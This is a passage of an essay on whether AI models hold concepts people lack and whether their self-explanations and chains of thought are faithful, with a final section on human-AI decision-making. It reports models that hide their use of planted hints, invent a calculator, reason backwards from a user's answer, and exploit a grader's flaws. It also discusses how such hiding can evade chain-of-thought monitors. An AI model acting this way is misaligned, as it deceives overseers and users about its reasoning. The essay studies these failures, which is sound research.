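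This produces many directions, including familiar ideas and quirks of a single position, so the team applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. The team took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. Training on the concept's positions helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

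The second filter tested for novelty. The team recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and on the same number from games between strong human players. They kept a concept only if the activations from AlphaZero's games were consistently better than those from the human games for reconstructing its direction, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. At one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games had 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games, although the positions were about equally varied.

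Both sets of activations came from AlphaZero, however, so the filter shows only that an idea is poorly represented in the games people play. A grandmaster might know the idea and have chosen not to use it.

The team then tested four grandmasters, all of whom had won some kind of world championship title. The players first solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper gives percentages, from which the numbers of puzzles can be calculated.

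| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, though one did so by only a single puzzle. No comparison group practised on unrelated puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from easier puzzles in the second test or from getting used to the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play. But the scores may also understate what the players had learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

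The grandmasters' comments also show what kind of concepts these were. In one puzzle, AlphaZero prepares to advance the pawn in front of its own king, against the usual advice to keep the king sheltered. A grandmaster called the plan "not natural" but could explain its purpose. In another puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small pawn move, which makes it possible to sacrifice the queen several moves later. Players already knew both techniques, provoking pawn moves and sacrificing queens. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in what it treats as relevant in a given position, since nobody taught it the rules of thumb that beginners learn.

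Hewitt and colleagues call these concepts alien but learnable. The evidence supports "learnable" better than "alien". If a player can learn an idea from four examples and explain it in ordinary chess terms, then people were able to understand the idea even though it was new to them.

### Whether models converge

Language models learn from human writing, so they ought to share more of our concepts than AlphaZero, which had no human games to learn from. Some researchers have studied whether models trained separately come to represent the world in the same way. According to Pierucci and colleagues, Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that they do. Under this proposal, called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, increasingly capable models approach a single statistical picture of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images.

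Researchers test such a claim by giving two models the same items and comparing which items each model represents as similar. But a measure of similarity can depend on the models' size as well as on what they have learned. When Gröger, Wen and Brbić recalibrated the measures to allow for size, the evidence that models converge overall became much weaker, but the evidence that they agree about close neighbours remained. For example, two models might both place "violin" next to "viola" and "cello" but differ in whether they place musical instruments closer to tools or to toys.

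This leaves room for differences between models, but it doesn't show that any of those differences are beyond human understanding. A model can also store a familiar concept in an unfamiliar form. Pierucci and colleagues cite work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside language models, which used the circle for calculations that wrap around from Sunday to Monday. Few people would describe their own knowledge of the week that way, but anyone can understand the arrangement.

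A missing word also doesn't imply a missing concept. Russian has separate everyday words for lighter and darker blue where English has one, but English speakers can still see the difference. Pierucci and colleagues describe another hypothesis that offers a more useful clue, which is that features shared by many networks are especially likely to match responses in the human brain. If this is right, anyone looking for machine-native concepts might do better to start with features that only one model has, but an accident of training would also show up in only one model.

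### How much fits into words

Two recent methods take a more direct approach by examining, in different senses, how much of a model's activations can be put into words.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models to do this. The first model in each pair receives an activation from the model under study and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second sees only those paragraphs and tries to reconstruct the activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training rewards them for accurate reconstruction. The score is

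1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of always guessing the average activation)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The pairs scored 0.3 to 0.4 after first practising on summaries of the original text, and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

The scores suggest that English can express 60% to 80% of what is in an activation, unless the two models may have developed a private code that carries information no reader could find in the text. The team tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The scores dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning. But this depended on the practice with summaries. In some early runs without it, the descriptions became garbled while the score kept rising.

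A more serious problem is that the second model can infer some things on its own. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a variant that receives activations from twelve consecutive positions in the text. The variant's descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens word for word, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. The researchers then trained a reconstructing model on only the last twelve tokens of the text. It scored 0.64 without any description, while the variant scored about 0.8. Based on their other tests, they don't think the quoting is a major problem at present.

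It matters a good deal, though, for the question of machine-native concepts. Given a quotation, a copy of the model can repeat much of the original computation and arrive at a similar activation, including any concept in it that people lack. Similarly, AlphaZero could reconstruct its whole assessment of a chess position from standard notation, but the notation wouldn't teach a grandmaster anything about why AlphaZero rated the position highly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the English description takes the place of the compressed code in an ordinary autoencoder. A code only has to let the receiver reconstruct the message, which it can do without explaining anything.

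The descriptions are still informative. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed that it represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it answered, which led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions also suggested that Claude represented 26% of the problems in a standard programming test as a test, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Claude's answers mentioned neither the user's language nor the test, but both are concepts that people already have.

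(The descriptions also invent details. One, about a text on Korean historical records, named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. The team found the general theme more reliable than the specifics.)

### The words a model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, made a narrower measurement of how a small change in an activation affects a model's tendency to produce each token in its vocabulary, either immediately or later. Averaging these effects over a thousand texts gave them one direction per token, representing a general readiness to use that word. They use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that combine only a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. Any activation has a part inside the J-space and a remainder outside it.

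In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 while it copied a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the strongest directions included "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones, although it wrote neither number.

The part inside the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Across many concepts, typically only 6% to 7% of the pattern a concept produced when a user asked about it was inside the J-space. This small part had most of the influence on what the model reported. When the model had silently chosen an item, such as a sport, the researchers replaced part of that item's pattern with the corresponding part for a different item. Replacing the part inside the J-space brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest, scaled to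 the same strength.

So more than 90% of the variation lies outside the words a model is ready to use, but people could still have concepts for most of it. In another experiment, the model read a passage in the past tense and had to predict the next word. It continued in the past tense, so it must have represented the tense somewhere, but "past" was among the strongest words only when the researchers asked when the events took place. Anthropic reports that when researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it could still speak fluently, recall simple facts and use correct grammar, which linguists have concepts for.

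The two methods give such different figures because the autoencoder method counts whatever a copy of the model can reconstruct from several paragraphs, while the J-space includes only what a few single tokens can express. In its basic form, the J-space has no direction for a concept that takes two tokens to name. Neither figure puts a limit on how much of an activation is machine-native, and a concept that people lack could be in the part that the autoencoder reconstructs.

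### What the remainder might be

Suppose an autoencoder scores 0.7. The missing 30% may be partly noise, meaning variation that the model doesn't use. Researchers could check by replacing the missing part with its average value. If the model's output stays the same across many different texts, that part probably contained nothing to describe.

The method may also have failed to describe something quite ordinary. In one safety test, Claude sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, yet the descriptions of activations right next to those words didn't mention the suspicion. The team also studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Descriptions from an autoencoder that read activations just before the middle of the network sometimes mentioned this motive. Descriptions from autoencoders that read a layer two-thirds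 of the way through did not, though they often mentioned particular habits that resulted from it. Scores were also still rising slowly with more training, and the descriptions had to be shorter than 500 tokens, so more training or longer descriptions would presumably recover part of the missing 30%.

Only what remained after both checks would be a candidate for a concept that models use and people lack. The published scores don't separate these possibilities, so they don't justify treating the whole remainder as alien or dismissing it as noise.

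### Why researchers mostly find familiar concepts

Interpretability researchers keep finding familiar concepts in models, such as refusal, sentiment, location and truth. Pierucci and colleagues compare the lack of unfamiliar ones to a question attributed to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who wondered why nobody had seen any sign of other civilisations in such a large universe. They argue that researchers have mostly looked for what they already knew. If so, the findings are weak evidence that models contain little else.

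Many methods need a human concept to start from. Researchers train a probe, a small program that reads a property from activations, on examples that people have already labelled. Other methods compare activations on texts that do and don't show a trait such as flattery, so someone has to think of the trait first. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features, don't need labels, but researchers commonly judge the features by whether people can give them a sensible name.

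The two newer methods have a similar bias toward concepts that have names. The J-space has a direction for each token in the vocabulary and no others. The natural language autoencoders were trained on summaries written by another Claude model, with a penalty that kept their writing close to ordinary prose. The team then tested them on questions with known answers, such as a user's occupation. These choices make sense if the goal is readable descriptions, but a concept without a name would be unlikely to show up. Schut and colleagues avoided this problem at the first step by starting from the moves that AlphaZero's search preferred instead of from a list of chess ideas.

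The selection problem weakens an argument against machine-native concepts, but it isn't evidence that they exist. A simpler explanation for the familiar results is that models trained on human writing learn mostly human concepts. Both explanations can be true, and nobody knows how much each contributes. Hewitt and colleagues warn that researchers are biased towards seeing human-like things in networks because those are exciting to find. A machine-native concept would be at least as exciting, so researchers looking for one might be too quick to mistake a badly labelled feature for one.

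### A test for a discovery

Pierucci and colleagues want researchers to search for candidates in one set of texts and test them on another, using a procedure fixed in advance. Someone who compares thousands of internal patterns with thousands of possible effects will find some striking matches by chance. They also suggest a way to weigh the evidence that changing a pattern does more than any disturbance of the same size would:

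Bayes factor = P(data | the pattern has an effect of its own) / P(data | it has no effect of its own)

A value of 20 would mean that the results are twenty times as probable if the pattern has its own effect as if it does not. This precaution is necessary because a feature can reliably appear with a recognisable kind of input and still have little influence on what the network computes, as a cited study found.

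That would show that the model uses the pattern, but not that people lack the concept. The AlphaZero study suggests a stricter test, which is to try to teach the concept. Researchers could collect texts that activate the pattern strongly and texts that don't, then use them to train a small network and a group of people to predict which new texts will activate it. The network would have no connection to the original model, since otherwise it might already have the concept. The people would get plenty of time, feedback and the best descriptions available, and researchers would compare them with a group that practised on an unrelated pattern.

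| Result on new texts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| People succeed with a description alone | The concept is familiar, or people can build it from familiar ones |
| People succeed only after studying examples | The concept is new to people but learnable |
| The network succeeds and people keep failing | The concept may be beyond the people tested |
| Neither succeeds | The examples are too few, or there is no stable concept |

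The network tests whether the examples contain enough information. Without it, people's failure could just mean that the researchers chose poor examples. People might also fail because a task strains their memory or attention. For example, hardly anyone would notice a pattern that depended on distant words sharing a certain letter, even though everyone would understand it once told. Participants should therefore be allowed to take notes and use a computer to search and count. Even then, somebody might later find a description that made the concept easy, so the third result could never be final.

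One small part of the chess study resembles that third result. A concept about playing for space while behind in material had passed the teachability filter, which means an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying the concept, then missed the move in another puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues conclude that the player probably didn't learn the concept and may have needed more examples. But the student network was a version of AlphaZero, and the grandmaster had no trouble explaining AlphaZero's plan in the first puzzle, including a queen move that "didn't occur to me".

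## Whether a model's explanation in human terms is true

The grandmaster explained AlphaZero's plan after seeing its moves, but AlphaZero may have preferred those moves for other reasons. An explanation can be clear, and can even justify a move, without being faithful to the process that produced the move. Language models write explanations of this kind about themselves, and these usually sound like a person's because the models learned from human writing.

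### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a simple case. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95 without writing any working. They then traced the patterns of activation that had led to the answer:

1. One set of patterns estimated the size of the sum. It treated the problem as something near 36 plus something near 60, and put the total near 92.
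2. Another set found the last digit. It responded to one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, and the model had in effect memorised that such sums end in 5.
3. The two results together gave 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Schools teach this method, and it gives the right answer. The part about 6 and 9 resembles the step that found the last digit, but in the traced calculation the 9 in 95 came from the estimate, not from a carried 1.

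Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to add "in its head" without such a guide, so nothing forced its explanations to match how it adds.

The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so it may have missed something. But the researchers also tested whether the last-digit pattern affected the model's output. The same pattern was active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of a journal with its publication year, 1995. When they replaced it with the pattern for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

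Claude explained its addition after answering, so the explanation couldn't have helped produce the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can be part of the computation. When Claude wrote out how to find the square root of 0.64, the tracing showed that it had used the square root of 64. But when a problem required the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't calculate, it sometimes claimed to have used a calculator that it didn't have. In another version, the user said he had worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8.

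### Planting a hint

Tracing even a short prompt takes hours of human effort. A quicker test, which Anthropic researchers used in 2025, is to plant a hint and see whether the model admits to using it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes their results and repeats the experiment on more models. A model first answers a multiple-choice question without help. It then gets the same question with a hint that points to a particular option, which in Young's version is always wrong. If the model switches to that option, the researchers count the hint as having influenced it and check the chain of thought for an acknowledgement:

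faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

Young reports that in the Anthropic study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they learned to exploit them but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

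Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. Across 10,276 answers influenced by a hint, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate varied by model, from 39.7% to 89.9%, and by hint.

| What the hint claimed | Influenced answers | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
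| Data attached to the question give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

These results don't show that models became more honest between 2025 and 2026. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, almost twice the earlier one. He attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counts as an acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model. The figures also depend on who or what judges the responses, and for Qwen3.5-27B one method of marking gave 68.3% and another 98.9%.

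The lowest rate in the table may also be too low. The hint about an earlier conversation changed only about 11% of answers, and some of those might have changed after any alteration to the wording, in which case there was no influence from the hint for the model's working to mention. Still, even on the most favourable figures, the working for many answers omits what changed them.

Users who see only the final answer learn much less. A cruder keyword count found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. Young concludes that models suppress the admission, though they may just be writing short answers.

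Hints are artificial, and a model's explanations might be more faithful without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. For example, it might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

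### Steps that look alike

A chain of thought may mention everything relevant and still give a misleading picture of which parts mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step changed the chance that a model would reach the answer it eventually gave:

effect of a step = P(same answer, continuing after the step) − P(same answer, continuing from before it)

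They estimated these probabilities by having the model continue 50 times from each point. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and would check, which made no difference to the probability. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, which raised the probability from about 52% to about 94% because the model had found a wrong sign. A reader would have had little reason to think only one of the two remarks mattered. Other language models, asked to pick out the important steps, did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best result the measurements allowed.

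Du and colleagues also found that larger models, and models that reason at length, more often had a high chance of success from the first step. They think that in these cases the model has effectively solved the problem before it starts writing. I doubt that this follows. A careful accountant is almost certain to get a sum right before she starts it, but she still needs to work it out on paper. By this measure, a step that every continuation would include has no effect, even if the model needs it.

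Removing steps from a model's written reasoning directly tests whether its answer depends on them. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), a preprint, reports that fewer than 18% of steps were necessary to the answer in general-purpose models, compared with 74–88% in o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason, on five of six tasks. If the result holds up, whether the written reasoning is part of the computation depends heavily on how developers trained the model. Du and colleagues cite compatible work finding that chains of thought tend to be faithful when the model can't succeed without them.

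### Whether models can report their own states

Claude's account of how it did addition was wrong, but models might still be able to report some of what happens inside them. To test this, researchers need to know what the correct report would be. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) solved this by inserting a concept he had chosen. He recorded the activations produced by a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added them to the model's activations while it processed an unrelated conversation. Then he asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

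When asked whether it noticed an injected thought, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes replied at once that it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting. It hadn't yet written anything from which it could have inferred this. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 succeeded about 20% of the time when the injection was at the best layer and strength. Lindsey says that failure is still the norm, and that other details in the replies, such as how intense the thought felt, may be invented.

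In another experiment, he made it look as if the model had answered "bread" for no reason. When asked about it, the model replied that the word was an accident. But when he added the activations for "bread" to the earlier part of the conversation, its reply treated the word as intended. The model's answer evidently depended on some record of its earlier state, which the experimenter could falsify.

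Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, gave three smaller open models a stricter task. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or at none, and the model had to identify the position. Using concepts selected because the models located them best, the team found that the models identified the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for random guessing. One small group of components influenced whether the model reported an injection, and another helped to choose the position. When the team reset the first group, the model tended to report no injection even though the second group still carried the location. A model can therefore give a false report about its own state while holding accurate information about it.

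Critics think that such models may only be detecting that something is unusual. Zou and colleagues answer that detecting an internal change is a form of introspection if the report depends on the change. *Latent Introspection* (2026) adopts a similarly narrow definition and doesn't claim that models have a dedicated ability to monitor themselves. Introspection in this narrow sense is enough to show that some self-reports have a basis in the model's internal state. But naming a planted concept is much easier than explaining how several calculations combined to produce 95, and none of these experiments shows that a model can give such an explanation.

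### How well people explain themselves

People can't observe most of what their own brains do either. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts the processing that controls posture and breathing, which we can't observe, with a deliberate plan to go shopping, which we can describe. This leaves open whether we can observe the causes of our judgements.

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgments. In one of their experiments, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best, and they tended to prefer the one on the far right. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when asked, almost everybody denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain themselves largely by applying common theories about why people do things.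 Their evidence was that outsiders who only heard about a situation often gave the same explanations as the people who had been in it.

Later work has both extended and limited this conclusion. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice, and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. But Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers may have been right about the stockings. The shoppers may have looked from left to right and moved on to each new pair that seemed at least as good as the last. In that case they were judging quality, as they said, and position affected their choice only indirectly. In 1980 K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people report their thoughts more accurately while having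 them than when explaining them afterwards. In the five studies by Morris and colleagues, people often described their own choices accurately, which also suggests that Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion was too broad.

So unfaithful explanation is a human-like trait, at least in form. The shopper who praised the fabric and the model that described carrying the 1 both gave the usual explanation in their culture for such a result. A model that changes its answer after reading a professor's opinion, and then defends the new answer on other grounds, is also doing something people often do.

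Listeners have more reason to rely on a person's explanation of a decision than on a model's. When a physician explains why she chose one patient over another, she may be wrong about herself, but her theory of how physicians decide comes from generations of people with similar minds, so it has a fair chance of being roughly true of her. The same theory may not be true of a model. For example, Claude gave the schoolbook account of how it added 36 + 59, which would have been correct for most adults but was false for Claude. Listeners may also not think to check a human-sounding explanation, because they judge it by what they know about people, which serves them well elsewhere.

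A single model may also give the same false account to millions of users, whereas different physicians make different mistakes. Developers can train a model's explanations directly, which could make them sound better without making them more accurate.

### What training does to the working

Developers monitor chains of thought, both by reading them and with programs, to catch misbehaviour before it does harm. This works because a model can't easily hide intermediate results that it must write down to solve a hard problem. In a 2025 paper, several OpenAI researchers and their co-authors called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

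The match between a model's written reasoning and its actual computation is fragile because training rewards other things. If developers reward only correct answers, the reasoning has to be useful to the model but not to anybody else. It could become abbreviated, or it could omit a shortcut the model took, as in the experiment where models learned to exploit hints and hardly ever mentioned it. If developers instead reward reasoning that looks sensible and harmless, the model can get the reward by writing such text without changing its computation. When a monitor finds a suspicious plan in the reasoning, developers therefore face an awkward choice about whether to train it away, since doing so may remove the plan or only the evidence of it.

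Monitoring doesn't require complete faithfulness, however, because a self-serving explanation may still mention misconduct. In Young's results, models acknowledged hints about stolen answers more than twice as often as hints about an earlier conversation. That difference is useful to a monitor looking for misconduct.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tests whether training can make a model's working easier to monitor. In one of its three methods, a language model judges the working during training. Three other models monitor the working before and after training, so a model that had learned only to satisfy its training judge would not automatically score well. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

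### Reasoning without text

Some models feed their internal activations back in as input instead of writing a word, so they leave no written working to read. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) examines models that do this for a fixed number of steps, sometimes after a further calculation on the activations, and then return to writing words to give their answer.

Developers have a reason to want this, because turning activations into text discards much of the information in them, as *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) notes. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, each token can carry at most 17 bits, while the activations behind it may consist of thousands of numbers. Fewer steps also take less computation.

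Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, used small models with about a billion weights to test how much a monitor loses when a model doesn't write out its reasoning. On school mathematics, a model that wrote out its steps got 61.9% right, two that reasoned in activations got about 56%, and one that answered immediately got 25.5%. The researchers then trained all the models to exploit hints and tried to detect when a hint had changed the answer.

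In mathematics, the model's written steps helped monitors because the steps sometimes led to one answer while the model gave another. The written reasoning was less useful on everyday questions, where many arguments can support the same answer. The most consistent monitor across all the models was a probe that read the activations at the answer. In this experiment, what a monitor could detect depended more on the task and on access to the activations than on whether the model reasoned in words.

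This is surprisingly encouraging, but the probe became less reliable when the team moved to a different set of everyday questions, and a probe trained to detect the use of hints can't detect anything else. Someone reading a chain of thought may find a motive that nobody had thought to look for, as Wijk and colleagues did when they studied why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Methods that translate activations into words might reveal some of these unexpected motives, but their descriptions would need checking too.

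### Checking an explanation

Lindsey sets four conditions for a genuine report of an internal state. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The dependence must be internal, which rules out a model that reads its own earlier output. And the model must represent the state as its own, rather than only output a word that happens to be active. Someone who wants to know why a model refused a loan can do without the last two conditions. She needs the explanation to be true, even if the model worked it out by reading its earlier output.

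The obvious test of a model's explanation is whether it predicts the model's behaviour. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a version in which researchers change the factors described as decisive in the chain of thought and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. Researchers should also change factors it omits, since the hint experiments show that omissions are common, and ask an outsider to guess the model's reasons, as Nisbett and Wilson did with people. If the guess predicts the model's behaviour in new cases as well as the model's explanation does, the explanation may be right, but it provides no evidence of self-knowledge.

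*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports the objection that tests of this kind measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside. This matters because different methods can give the same output. In the addition case, carrying the 1 and combining an estimate with a last digit both give 95, and they can also produce the same mistake. A child who forgets to carry gets 85, and so does a model whose estimate is 88 instead of 92, because 85 is then the nearest number that ends in 5.

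To tell the two methods apart, researchers would have to change something inside the model. They could replace the pattern for 6 and 9 with the pattern for 1 and 2, whose sum ends in 3 and leaves nothing to carry. If Claude adds as it said it did, the tens would come to 8 and it should answer 83. If Claude gets the tens from the estimate near 92, it should answer 93.

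## Whether knowing how an AI reasons makes it more useful

Someone who only wants the sum of 36 and 59 can use Claude's answer without knowing how Claude got it. But Sandis and Harper claimed in 2017 that AI will be more useful to us the better we understand how it reasons. The claim is more plausible when the answer may be wrong and a person has to decide whether to accept it.

### When two judges are better than one

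Suppose a loan officer and an AI each judge correctly, for 80 applicants out of 100, whether the applicant will repay. If they are wrong about the same 20 people, they always agree, and together they can't beat 80%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about only 4 people, and at least one of them is right about the other 96. But they disagree about 32 of those 96, and the officer has to work out who is right each time. If she tossed a coin, she would get 16 of the 32 right. With the 64 that both got right, that makes 80, the same as she gets on her own.

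More generally, let w be the number of applicants out of 100 about whom both are wrong, and q the share of disagreements that she settles correctly:

applicants judged correctly = (60 + w) + 2(20 − w) × q

The first part counts the applicants about whom both are right, and the second those about whom only one is.

| Errors | Both wrong (w) | Disagreements | Right if q = 50% | Right if q = 75% | Right if q = 100% |
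|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 20 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Partly shared | 14 | 12 | 80 | 83 | 86 |
| Independent | 4 | 32 | 80 | 88 | 96 |

The officer may gain from using the AI because the two make different mistakes, and an account of the AI's reasoning might help her get that benefit. If the AI rejected someone because of a late payment that she knows was the bank's fault, she has a good reason to overrule it. An AI that reasoned as she does might be easier to check, but it would probably share more of her mistakes, so she would gain less from using it.

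The officer's position is harder if the AI is much better than she is. Suppose it is right 90% of the time and she is right 60% of the time, again with independent errors. They disagree about 42 of every 100 applicants, and the AI is right about 36 of those. She can match its 90% by always deferring to it, but she can beat it only if she is right more often than not when she overrules it.

### The average result

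People working with AI usually do better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compared performance using Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by how much individual scores typically vary. The combinations beat people alone (g = 0.64) but fell short of the better of the two (g = −0.23). Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

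Vaccaro and her co-workers discuss a study that used the same procedure for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone scored 55% on the reviews and 81% on the birds. With the AI's help they scored 69% and 90%. If the errors had been independent, either the person or the AI would have been right about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. People with the AI's help therefore got most of the possible gain on birds, but they did worse on reviews than the AI alone. Vaccaro and her co-workers suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

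Explanations made no significant difference in this analysis, and neither did telling people how confident the AI was. But most of the experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). This time, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave explanations.

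That association is weak support for Sandis and Harper. The experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways, and the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory. People also gained more from AI that was better than they were, and with such an AI, anything that persuades them to follow it more often will tend to raise their scores, whether or not they understand it. (AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the figures, and the team's final checks by hand covered only 30 papers at each stage.)

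The combinations of people and AI also did better when each handled different parts of a task. To divide the work sensibly, a person needs to know which parts the AI does well, but she can learn that from its past results without knowing how it reasons.

### Explanations and reliance

Experiments that add explanations to an AI's answers can show whether people then decide better or only follow the AI more. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people judge whether someone earned more than a certain income, or whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time. Some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

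The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but they led people to follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made people worse at telling the AI's correct predictions from its mistakes, which in the loan officer's case would mean a lower q.

A second experiment, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. Their accuracy rose substantially, to 49.8%, after they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their average confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation. The researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so they would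 have scored much higher by copying an AI with that record. Participants who were more confident at the start were less likely to adopt an answer that conflicted with their own.

These results count against the idea that explanations reliably help, but they are less decisive about whether understanding how a model works helps. GPT-4o wrote its explanations to accompany a prediction, and a model's account of itself can be false, so someone could read one carefully and end up knowing less about how the model works.

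A 2025 study by Martens and colleagues, which Marusich and colleagues cite, comes closer to testing comprehension. One method scored how much each piece of information contributed to a prediction, and a language model turned the scores into a short story. People who read the stories understood the model's reasoning much better than people who saw only the scores, but they agreed with its decisions no more or less often. The stories might still have made people's decisions more accurate by helping them judge when to agree with the model.

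### When explanations help

An explanation can improve a decision only if it gives the person relevant information she wasn't already using. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures how much better an ideal decision-maker could do with the explanation than with the participants' own judgements alone, then compares that with how much the participants actually improved.

The method gave different results for two earlier experiments. When people had to detect deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. When they had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations added little, because they contained hardly any information that the participants' own judgements didn't already reflect. This difference seems natural, since people can usually tell without highlighting that "dreadful" is a negative word, but are less familiar with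 the signs of a fake review. According to the analysis, people could also have improved their accuracy by roughly 10% in one experiment and 15% in the other by making full use of the information in the texts. It suggests first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they missed.

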